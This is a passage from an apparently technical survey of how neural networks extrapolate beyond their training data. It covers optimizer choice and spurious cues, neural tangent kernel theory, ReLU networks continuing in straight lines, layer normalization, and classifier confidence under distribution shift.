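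They explain the difference with a two-dimensional problem. One cloud of negative examples lies on the left, and two clouds of positive examples lie on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates most of the examples, but the best boundary bends around the negative cloud. In a two-layer ReLU network under gradient flow, every unit's weights turn towards the horizontal axis, which gives the straight boundary. Sign descent takes steps of the same size in both directions whenever the vertical gradient isn't zero, so many units settle at 45° and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. With 5,000 training examples and the logistic loss, Adam's advantage on ordinary test data was 0.32 points, much smaller than on the digits with swapped patches.

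In one image dataset, each image joins a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches that label in 95% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks mostly followed the digit. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, it rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. Both networks had therefore learned something about the vehicles that their original last layers hardly used, and the Adam network had learned more. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI. On an artificial task with yes-or-no inputs, its test accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 89.6% for SGD.

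Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that SGD can also be the better choice. They added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that identified the label, then trained a convolutional network to recognize the digits and tested it on images without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel and the pixel in the test images indicated the wrong digit. Adam also sometimes did worse than SGD.

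The theory behind this experiment concerns two-layer linear networks. As in matrix completion, gradient flow from a small initialization learns the strongest component first. Under spectral descent, every singular value follows min(t², s), where s is its target, so the components are learned together and the weaker one is completed first. For example, components with targets of 4 and 1 both reach 1 at t = 1, and the larger one reaches 4 at t = 2. SGD relies on the digit for longer before the pixel begins to matter if the digit is the stronger feature, but learns the pixel first if the pixel is stronger.

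The maximum-margin solutions for a single training input with a reliable feature and a cue show the same reversal. Suppose that the cue later changes sign while the reliable feature keeps its size:

| Reliable feature, cue | Optimizer | Weights | Largest reversed cue still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Gradient descent | (0.1, 0.3) | just under 1/3 |
| 1, 3 | Sign descent | (0.25, 0.25) | just under 1 |
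| 3, 1 | Gradient descent | (0.3, 0.1) | just under 9 |
| 3, 1 | Sign descent | (0.25, 0.25) | just under 3 |

Sign descent gives both features the same weight regardless of their sizes, so it is safer when the cue is larger than the reliable feature and riskier when the cue is smaller.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Vasudeva and colleagues mostly tested cues that were easier to learn than the reliable feature, and they note that a bias towards simple solutions isn't always harmful. The pixel experiment is better evidence on this question because changing one property of the cue produced both outcomes. It doesn't show how to tell in advance which feature is stronger in a real dataset, where strength is harder to define than a pixel's brightness.

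The measurements also differ. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a developer can't identify that point without test data that lack the cue. The final networks in their standard setup still differed in the same direction. On images where the digit and pixel disagreed, networks trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and those trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy also depends strongly on the learning rate and weight decay, so any ranking of optimizers on that dataset is tentative.

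### Structure shared between domains

Learning all components together can also hurt when the data contain no misleading cue. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, a simplified version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain encoded the numbers 1 to 4 as its own set of four perpendicular vectors, and the network always had to map each number to the same output vector. Every domain had its own input or output layer, but all shared a 64 × 64 hidden layer. In training, each input domain appeared only with its matching output domain and the next one, which left 35 of the 49 combinations unseen.

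Both SGD and spectral descent fit the 14 training combinations. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the unseen combinations, while the spectral network did poorly on them. The hidden layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, enough to represent four numbers in one common form. Its effective rank was much higher after spectral descent, which indicates that the network had learned the combinations more separately.

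The proposed explanation is that a representation used by all the domains receives gradients from every training combination. Under gradient descent, these gradients add up, so the shared representation grows faster than one that serves a single combination. Orthogonalization removes this speed advantage, so which representation the network learns depends on other conditions, such as the initial weights. An earlier analysis of gradient descent in a similar setup supports the first part of this explanation. The evidence for the part about spectral descent is the experiment itself.

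A small Transformer showed the same contrast. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on steps of −2. With SGD, it predicted these sequences almost as well as those with steps of 2. It did poorly with Muon and also failed with Adam. With Adam and weight decay, it did learn the unseen step when the researchers let the weights start changing one attention head at a time. This fits the idea that the order of learning matters, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate.

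Replacing the squared error with the usual classification loss eliminated SGD's success in this task, as did adding layer normalization, adding the feedforward layers that Transformers normally have, or reducing the rank of the attention heads from 12 to 8. Language models typically use the first three, so the experiment is weak evidence that SGD would extrapolate better than Muon in language models.

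## Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

An optimizer can only select functions that the architecture can produce, and a ReLU network can only produce piecewise linear functions. A unit's output bends only where w·x + b crosses zero, where w is the unit's weight vector, x its input and b its bias. The graph of a network with one input is therefore a chain of straight segments joined at kinks, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. Piecewise linearity doesn't determine how far out the last kink is or how steep the final line is. For very wide networks, we can study both with the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

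### Very wide networks train like linear models

Close to its starting parameters θ₀, a network is approximately linear in its parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀), where φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

Here f₀ is the untrained network. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, so many parameters share the work of fitting the data that each one barely moves. The gradient φ(x) then stays almost constant, and the approximation holds until the end of training. Gradient descent is in effect solving a linear regression with φ(x) in place of the input x, so it reaches the exact fit nearest the start, as in ordinary regression:

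f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The matrix K contains the similarities K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) between training inputs, k(x) contains the similarities between x and each training input, and f₀(X) contains the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs. As the width goes to infinity, the random starting parameters average out and the similarity becomes a fixed function, the NTK. This function depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting parameters, but not on the seed or the labels.

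If the network starts at the zero function, training selects the function φ(x)·β that fits the data with the shortest β. The length of this β is the function's kernel norm, so training selects the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit the data.

In a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and no bias terms, each hidden unit is active only on inputs with the same sign as its input weight. With standard normal starting weights, K(x, x′) is xx′ if the two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network starts from the zero function and is trained on the single example (2, 6). Its prediction at 5 is then K(5, 2)·6/K(2, 2) = 10·6/4 = 15, and it follows the line y = 3x for all positive inputs. It predicts 0 for all negative inputs, including −5, where linear regression would give −15.

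### Splines and straight continuations

With bias terms, the kinks can lie anywhere, and the network can fit many points on a curve. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out which curve gradient descent selects when a network has one input and one wide hidden layer. Let h be the difference between the trained and the untrained function. Up to an error of order 1/√n for n hidden units, h minimizes

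∫ h″(x)²/ζ(x) dx

among the functions that fit the data. The weighting ζ(x) is large where the untrained network has many kinks with large input weights, so bending is cheap there. With Gaussian starting weights and biases of equal variance 1, the same curvature costs 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0. If the weights and biases instead start from uniform distributions with a wide enough range for the biases, ζ is constant over the data and h is the natural cubic spline. This smooth curve consists of cubic pieces, and its curvature falls to zero at the first and last data points.

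The theorem first subtracts a suitable linear function from the labels. It also covers only the interval between the smallest and largest training inputs. A version for several inputs covers any bounded region, including parts outside the data. For one choice of starting distribution, the solution there is

h(x) = Σ λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + u·x + v, with Σλⱼ = 0 and Σλⱼxⱼ = 0.

The two conditions cancel the terms that grow as the cube and the square of the distance from the origin. The remainder grows in proportion to the distance, at a rate that depends on the direction.

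*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) studies a different selection rule, which picks the exact fits with the smallest sum of squared weights, leaving out the biases and a separate linear term. Intuitively, an extremely weak weight decay would favor these fits. A unit a·max(0, wx + b) changes the slope by |aw| at its kink. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant and dividing a by it leaves the function unchanged, and among these rescalings ½(a² + w²) is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |aw|. The rule therefore minimizes the total absolute change in slope, whereas the spline rule minimizes squared curvature.

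A kink beyond the last data point would add to this cost without improving the fit. Hanin proved that every such solution continues the line through the last two data points, and likewise on the other side. Take the training points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) from the target x². The two rules then give these predictions, with the spline extended in a straight line beyond the data:

| x | Target x² | Natural cubic spline | Smallest squared weights |
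|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.2 | between 1.5 and 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.4 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 46.8 | 44 |

Several solutions tie for the smallest cost between x = 1 and x = 2. The data bend upwards at both points, so any convex chain of segments achieves this minimum if it stays below the straight line joining the points and above the extensions of the neighboring segments. If the data bent upwards at one point and downwards at the next, the solution would have to be straight between them.

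More training data reduces the error inside the range the data covers. For a target whose slope never exceeds L, Hanin bounds the error by 2L/m when m evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1. Outside the range, more data helps much less. If the target is x² and the training points lie between 0 and 3, adding points only brings the network's final line closer to the tangent at 3. That tangent is 6x − 9, which gives 51 at x = 10 instead of 100.

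Hanin didn't prove that gradient descent with vanishing weight decay reaches these solutions, but cites an earlier result that adding noise to the labels during stochastic gradient descent penalizes the same quantity. That result depends on how one treats the derivative of the ReLU.

### Along a ray from the origin

Xu and colleagues proved that straight continuation also holds with many inputs. Their theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the NTK regime, meaning infinite width, a particular random initialization and infinitesimal steps. Choose any direction v and move outwards through the points tv. The slope of the prediction along the ray,

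[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h,

approaches a constant β_v as t grows, and it comes within ε of that constant once t is of order 1/ε.

The rate depends on where the units switch on or off. Along the ray, a unit with weights w and bias b switches at t = −b/(w·v). If v has length 1 and the weights and biases are standard normal, about 1/(πT) of the units switch beyond t = T, which is 3.2% for T = 10 and 0.32% for T = 100. Beyond T, each of the other units contributes either zero or a straight line.

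The slope β_v can differ between directions, so the function as a whole need not be linear. For instance, |x₁| + |x₂| is linear along every ray from the origin but has a crease along each axis.

A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any ray. But the last kink could be far away. With a kink at every whole number, a network of about 1,000 units can stay within 0.25 of x² from −500 to 500. If the training data lie between −1 and 1, a network with the same kinks inside that interval but straight lines outside it fits them about as well. We can't tell from the number of pieces which of the two training will produce. Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds how quickly the function that gradient descent selects becomes straight.

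Xu and colleagues trained practical networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the data, and these lines explained almost all of the variation. The main text reports R² above 0.99 in every case, but the appendix reports it for more than 96% of results. The networks extrapolated linear functions and, with suitable settings, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, but not quadratic functions, sums of cosines or sums of square roots.

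### When the data miss a direction

A ReLU network can easily represent a linear target β·x, but it needs more data than linear regression to recover it. Xu and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, a two-layer network in the NTK regime converges to the target everywhere if the training distribution covers all directions. Covering all directions means that the distribution's support contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin.

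The condition is easiest to understand for a network without bias terms. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so its value at one point determines its values along the whole ray from the origin through that point. However, a value on one ray need not determine the values on the opposite ray, as we saw with the single training point (2, 6). Adding the point (−2, −6) determines the values on the opposite ray and completes the line.

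In d dimensions, a network without bias terms can recover the target exactly from 2d examples whose inputs are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Linear regression needs only d examples. Xu and colleagues tested the exact infinite-width kernel on such a set of 2d examples and found zero error.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks on data that lacked some directions. They either held one input coordinate constant or allowed only negative values in 1, 16 or 32 coordinates. The error on linear targets was much larger than with data in all directions. They connect this with misleading cues. If two features always occur together in the training data, the data lack directions in which one varies without the other, and a network may extrapolate wrongly even if the true rule is linear.

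### Data far from the origin

The theorem about rays concerns inputs far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considered the reverse case, where the training inputs all lie very far from the origin in the same direction and the test input is near it. Rotating all inputs around the origin leaves the NTK unchanged, but shifting them all by the same amount does not, so the two cases can behave differently.

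Kim's theorem implies that the prediction is quadratic near the origin in this limit. The prediction's second derivative along a direction can be zero, for example when that direction is perpendicular to the relevant feature directions.

For one input and a single distant training example on the positive side, the kernel formula can be worked out directly. With standard normal weights and biases and a start at the zero function, the prediction at u is proportional to

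1 + πu + 2u·arctan(u).

Near zero, the last term is approximately 2u², which gives the quadratic. At u = 1 it is 1.57 rather than 2, and for large u it grows linearly. The quadratic is therefore a good approximation near the origin but not exact, which is weaker than the theorem's claim about higher derivatives. The function curves because most of the untrained network's kinks lie near the origin, and a path from distant data back to the origin crosses them. ReLU networks thus become closer to linear as inputs move away from the origin, but not necessarily as they move away from the data.

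### Other activation functions

The theorems of Xu and colleagues apply only to ReLU units. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared three activation functions by training networks on x² between −3 and 3. All of the networks fit x² closely in this range. To the right of it, the ReLU network continued along roughly the line 6x − 9. The sigmoid network, whose units have outputs that level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other.

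The third network used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in Transformers. A GELU unit grows linearly in one direction and approaches zero in the other. Fitting x² normally takes some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left, so the network has growing units on both sides. In one network of 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the target is 40,000.

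Fourteen of the 15 GELU networks grew on both sides. The other had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left; it also had the worst fit among networks of its width. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was closer to x² than the other two, so a test just outside the data would not have revealed the long-range failure.

Xu and colleagues found that networks with other activations extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. Networks with tanh units extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough. Networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions with two layers but not with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

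Rocha and colleagues propose that a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly only if the target is piecewise linear and all its kinks lie inside the training region. By these conditions, a network can recover |x| from data on both sides of zero, but it can't continue a sawtooth with 50 teeth after training on only three. The conditions are not sufficient, because ReLU networks can fail to extrapolate even a linear function, which has no kinks, when the training data leave out a direction. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalization layers, since other networks may return to a constant prediction.

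### Building in the right non-linearity

Some networks that contain ReLU units nevertheless extrapolate well on nonlinear tasks. Xu and colleagues proposed that this happens when another part of the model performs the nonlinear steps, leaving only linear ones to the ReLU parts. To learn a product of two positive numbers, for example, one can take logarithms of the inputs and exponentiate the output, so that the network in between only has to add.

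They tested the idea on graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges. In each round, a small ReLU network computes a message from every neighbor of a node, and the model combines these messages into a new value for the node. If the task needs one answer for the whole graph, the model combines the values of all nodes after the last round. Most such models combine by adding.

The shortest path from a fixed starting node can be found with the Bellman–Ford algorithm. If d_k(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u, then

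d_k(u) = min over neighbors v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)].

A graph network that combines messages by taking their minimum matches this rule if its ReLU part learns to add two numbers. If it combines them by adding, the ReLU part has to approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear. Finding the maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any node, requires a maximum over nodes. Xu and colleagues proved that a one-layer graph network in the NTK regime learns this task if it takes the maximum, all nodes have the same features, and the training graphs are varied enough. They also proved that the version that adds does not extrapolate well.

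The third task was to predict the velocities of objects under gravity, known as the n-body problem. Here the nonlinearity went into the input. For each pair of objects, the improved features included

m_v·(x_v − x_u)/‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m_v is the mass of object v and x_v and x_u are the positions. These features contain no new information, but the next velocity is approximately linear in them. The mean percentage errors were:

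| Task and test data | Standard model | Nonlinearity built in |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree, outside the training distribution | 70.6 | 0.0 |
| Maximum degree, inside | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path, outside | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path, inside | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| n-body, unseen distances | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| n-body, unseen masses | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| n-body, inside | 1.2 | 0.7 |

For the first two tasks, the tests outside the training distribution included larger graphs and new graph structures, edge weights and node features. The standard models did far better inside that distribution, where their ReLU parts could approximate the missing step.

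Even with the right architecture, networks extrapolated well only after training on suitable graphs. For maximum degree, the error was 94.5% after training only on paths, where the maximum degree is always 2, and 0.0% after training on trees or general random graphs. For shortest paths, the error was 0.0% after training on general graphs. It was higher after training on very sparse or very dense graphs, at 33.6% for paths and 8.9% for complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes is joined.

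Adding the missing nonlinearity removed most of the error, which is strong evidence that its absence caused the failures. This fix is harder to apply to problems where nobody knows the rule. The gravity features already contain the inverse-square law, and choosing the minimum for shortest paths requires knowing how to solve the task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinearity often takes expert knowledge or a search over many models.

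### When the kernel changes during training

The NTK theorems assume that the gradients φ(x) stay fixed, but in practical networks they often change considerably, which researchers call feature learning. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, note that the best networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins. The diagonal networks discussed earlier also needed a large starting scale to approach the ℓ2 solution that a fixed kernel predicts. Jin and Montúfar cite a related result that when shallow ReLU networks start close to zero, their units settle into a limited set of features that depends on the data and not on the network's width.

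A formula by Domingos, published in 2020, still holds when the kernel changes. Let K_t(x, x′) be the similarity computed from the gradients at time t. For any differentiable model trained by gradient flow on the mean squared error of N examples,

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (2/N) Σₙ ∫ (f_t(xₙ) − yₙ)·K_t(x, xₙ) dt,

with the integral running from the start of training to time T. Each training example changes the prediction at x in proportion to its current error and its current similarity to x. If K_t stays fixed and training fits the data exactly, this reduces to the NTK formula. Otherwise, we need the whole course of training to evaluate it, so it can explain a prediction afterwards but can't forecast one from the architecture and the data alone.

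Guo and colleagues extended the formula to the average output of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and two other optimizers, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. They assume smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They argue that extrapolation fails when the gradient at a test input has components outside the span of the gradients at the training inputs, and their numerical experiments on simple examples agree. These components correspond to x⊥ in linear regression, except that here training can change which directions are missing.

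Finite ReLU networks that learn features must still eventually continue in straight lines, and experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that practical networks usually do so a short distance beyond the training data. The slopes of these lines are less certain. In the four-point example, a fixed kernel with uniform initialization gives a final slope of 5.4 and the rule of smallest squared weights gives 5, but neither theory covers a network trained between these two regimes.

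## When predictions stay bounded or return to the average

Predictions that continue in a straight line grow without limit unless the slope is zero, but many practical networks don't extrapolate this way. Some networks' predictions level off far from the training data. Others' predictions move back towards the average training label as inputs become less like the training data, and classifiers can become almost certain of one class.

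### One normalization layer bounds the output

Layer normalization takes a layer's outputs for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all these outputs by 10 doesn't change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) used the neural tangent kernel to analyse how layer normalization affects very wide, fully connected networks. Their theorems are about the prediction averaged over random starting parameters, which is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y in the earlier notation.

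Without layer normalization, the similarity K(x, xᵢ) between a test input x and a training input xᵢ grows without limit as x moves away from the origin, if the angle between them is less than 90°. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so it stays bounded only if the growing terms cancel. Ziomek and colleagues showed that if all the training inputs lie within 90° of one another and the labels aren't all zero, there is at least one direction in which the terms don't cancel. So for ReLU and similar activation functions, there is always a dataset that makes the average prediction grow without limit.

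A single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps K(x, x) below a constant C for every input. This is easiest to see when the normalization directly follows the first linear layer. The kernel then depends on two inputs only through

S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + s²) / √((‖x‖²/d + s²)(‖x′‖²/d + s²)),

where d is the number of input coordinates and s sets the size of the starting biases. Since S(x, x) = 1 however long x is, K(x, x) is the same for all inputs. With one input coordinate, s = 1 and x′ = 2, S is 0.93 at x = 10 and 0.90 at x = 100, and it approaches 0.89. The prediction therefore levels off as x grows. If the normalization comes later in the network, K(x, x) is a ratio of two functions of the length of x that grow at the same rate, so it also approaches a finite limit.

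The bound on the prediction follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With β again the shortest weight vector that fits the data,

|f(x)| ≤ ‖φ(x)‖·‖β‖ = √K(x, x)·√(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ max|yᵢ|·√(Cn/λ),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The formula in the paper grows only with the square root of the labels, which can't be right, because doubling every label doubles the prediction. The corrected version still gives a finite bound for any dataset.

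With the single training point (2, 6), the earlier ReLU network predicted 300 at x = 100. If layer normalization follows the first layer, the prediction never exceeds 6 in absolute value. With more data, the bound can be far above the largest label when two training inputs are very similar, because λ is then small.

### Other exact fits have no common bound

Ziomek and colleagues also proved that the architecture alone can't provide this guarantee. For some networks with layer normalization, some of the parameter settings that minimize the training loss produce arbitrarily large outputs.

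A simplified model that divides each input by its length and then applies a linear layer shows why. The training input (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If its label is 5, the weights (3, 4) + c·(4, −3) fit it for every c. At the new input (4, −3), the prediction is 5c, which is 5,000 for c = 1,000. Gradient descent on the linear layer, starting from zero, selects c = 0, so the prediction never exceeds 5 for any input.

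Each of these fits is bounded, since its output can't exceed the length of its weight vector. But no single bound covers them all, so the bound depends on which fit training selects.

### Tests on curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalization, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. With layer normalization, their predictions quickly levelled off, and where in the network it was applied made little difference. Levelling off is the wrong extrapolation for the straight-line data, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

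The protein test used 45,730 examples with nine physical and chemical features each. The networks were trained to predict a measure of structural deviation, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and then tested on larger proteins. On these larger proteins, R², the share of the variation that a model explains, was 0.50 with layer normalization and 0.31 without it. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, reached 0.27. On held-out smaller proteins, all the methods scored between 0.58 and 0.61. The network without normalization made more extreme predictions for large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area.

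In the last test, networks estimated age from photographs of faces. They were trained on four ethnic categories and tested on a fifth, labeled "Others". Over 250 seeds, R² on this category averaged 0.47 with layer normalization before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before both. The network without layer normalization did worst. The theorem explains this result less directly than the protein result, because a photograph of someone from another group isn't necessarily far from the origin.

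### Transformers can level off too early

Transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, point out that these connections can carry large values past the normalization layers inside the network. Internal normalization therefore doesn't bound a Transformer's output, but for any fixed parameters, normalization just before the final output layer does.

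They tested the consequences with in-context learning, in which a model receives examples of a new task as part of its input and its parameters stay fixed. For each task, the model saw input-output pairs from a polynomial and had to predict the output for another input. In training, the inputs and the polynomial's coefficients were between −1 and 1, while in the test the coefficients ranged from −σ to σ. Least squares solves this task exactly for any σ because there is no noise.

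For straight lines, the Transformer's mean squared error rose from 0.000009 at σ = 1 to 0.04 at σ = 2, 4.29 at σ = 5 and 27 at σ = 10, where always predicting zero would give about 44. As the targets grew, the predictions stopped at fixed upper and lower limits, whatever examples the model received.

The limits were only part of the problem. Naim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical Transformer without the final normalization, and its error still grew sharply with σ. Dividing each task's labels by their own scale, then multiplying the prediction by that scale, didn't remove the failure either. The researchers attribute part of the failure to attention, which combines information from the examples and may concentrate on only a few of them when the distribution shifts.

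### Classifiers grow confident along a ray

A classifier usually computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin, provided that no two classes' scores have identical slopes within any linear piece of the network.

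Every score eventually continues in a straight line, so the gap between the highest score and each of the others ends up growing in proportion to distance. If two classes start with equal scores and the gap grows by 2 per unit of distance, the confidence is 88% after one unit and 99.995% after five. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only increases the distance needed to reach a given confidence.

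Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images were brighter than any valid image can be. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images.

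They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. This raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a guarantee for networks with an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data. Final normalization bounds the scores, which also keeps confidence below 100%, but a score gap of only 10 between two classes already gives 99.995% confidence.

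### Predictions drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often moved towards the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that minimizes the average training loss when the model ignores its input:

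f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ).

For squared error, f* is the average training label. For the usual classification loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. If a network predicts a normal distribution, f* has the mean and variance of all the training labels. The predicted variance should then rise on unfamiliar inputs, as it did in experiments, so the drift doesn't happen simply because all outputs shrink towards zero.

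Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and a small language model on eight datasets with these three kinds of loss. The shifts included corrupted photographs, drawings of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs, skin images from another country and product reviews by new users. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The score was the classifier's average predicted probability that a test input came from the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if they are easy to tell apart. Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant solution when this score was higher.

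The score measures how recognizable a shift is, not how much it should affect the task. For instance, a test set containing only one familiar kind of image would score high even if the network handled those images well. The evidence from product reviews is weaker than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is often less confident on its mistakes even without a shift.

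### Why unfamiliar inputs produce weak signals

A layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. After training, the weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. Kang and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar inputs lay less along these directions, so the products became smaller in the later layers and the bias vectors determined most of the output. When they set the signal entering one of the last layers to zero, the remaining output was close to the optimal constant solution.

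They found similar trends in networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization (which rescales features using statistics from many examples) and with neither. Normalization may contribute to the drift, as Rocha and colleagues suggest, but the drift also occurs without it.

The theoretical explanation uses the margin results for homogeneous networks. Under gradient flow, sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks approach solutions in which every weight matrix is nearly rank one. If an input's features have only a small component along the one important direction in any layer, little of the signal reaches the output. If only the last layer has a bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (1 or −1) of the examples with the smallest margin. It therefore reflects the class frequencies only if the class proportions among these examples are roughly those of the full training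 set.

### Scaling an image and changing its kind

Hein and colleagues moved inputs outwards along a ray, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind or quality of the input. One small classifier can show both effects. Suppose 70% of the training labels belong to class A, and the log-odds of class A are 8z + 0.85, where z measures how strongly an input activates the learned feature. A typical training image of class A has z = 1, and the classifier gives class A a probability of 99.99%. For an unfamiliar image with z = 0.01, the probability is 72%, close to the class frequency. If we multiply that image by 100 and z grows in proportion, the probability returns to 99.99%.

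Ziomek and colleagues add that their condition for unlimited growth rarely holds in very high dimensions, where most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular. This argument depends on how the data are represented. For example, raw pixel values are never negative, so the angle between two unprocessed images can't exceed 90°.

The measurements by Hein and colleagues include changes of kind as well. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had these average confidences:

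| Input | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% |
| House numbers | 80.0% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% |
| Noise altered to maximize confidence | 100.0% |

Confidence fell on the unfamiliar photographs, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it stayed far above the 10% that a constant prediction would give each of ten equally common classes. It was also higher on noise than on photographs of classrooms. Predictions may therefore drift only slightly toward that constant, and they don't necessarily drift further on inputs that look stranger to people.

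Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead the network, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. In a network that estimated age from faces, blurring the images moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding isolated noisy pixels raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A shift can thus move predictions away from the constant when it strengthens a learned cue rather than removing it.

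### Using the constant guess to abstain

The optimal constant solution depends on the loss, so a developer can try to choose a loss for which that solution is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained networks to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 for abstaining, so the best constant prediction favors abstaining.

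On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the shift grew, while standard classifiers almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on data like the training set, but the reward-predicting networks earned much more under large shifts. Their rewards were fairly close to those of a classifier whose confidence was calibrated on the shifted data.

This method depends on the class frequencies. If 90% of the training images belonged to one class, always naming that class would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, which is better than abstaining. A network that returned to its constant solution would then assign unfamiliar images to the common class. Rocha and colleagues warn that people may be less suspicious of a plausible constant prediction than of one that grows without limit.

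## Spectral bias and what it predicts away from the data

The kernel formula for very wide networks gives their predictions at the end of training, and the same kernel determines how fast they learn each part of the target. Networks usually learn the slowly varying parts before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias or the frequency principle. This tendency helps explain how networks fill the gaps between training points, but it explains much less about their predictions beyond those points.

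### How fast each part of the error shrinks

We can write most functions on an interval or a circle as a sum of waves. For instance, sin x + sin 10x is the sum of a slow wave and a faster one that completes ten cycles for each cycle of the first.

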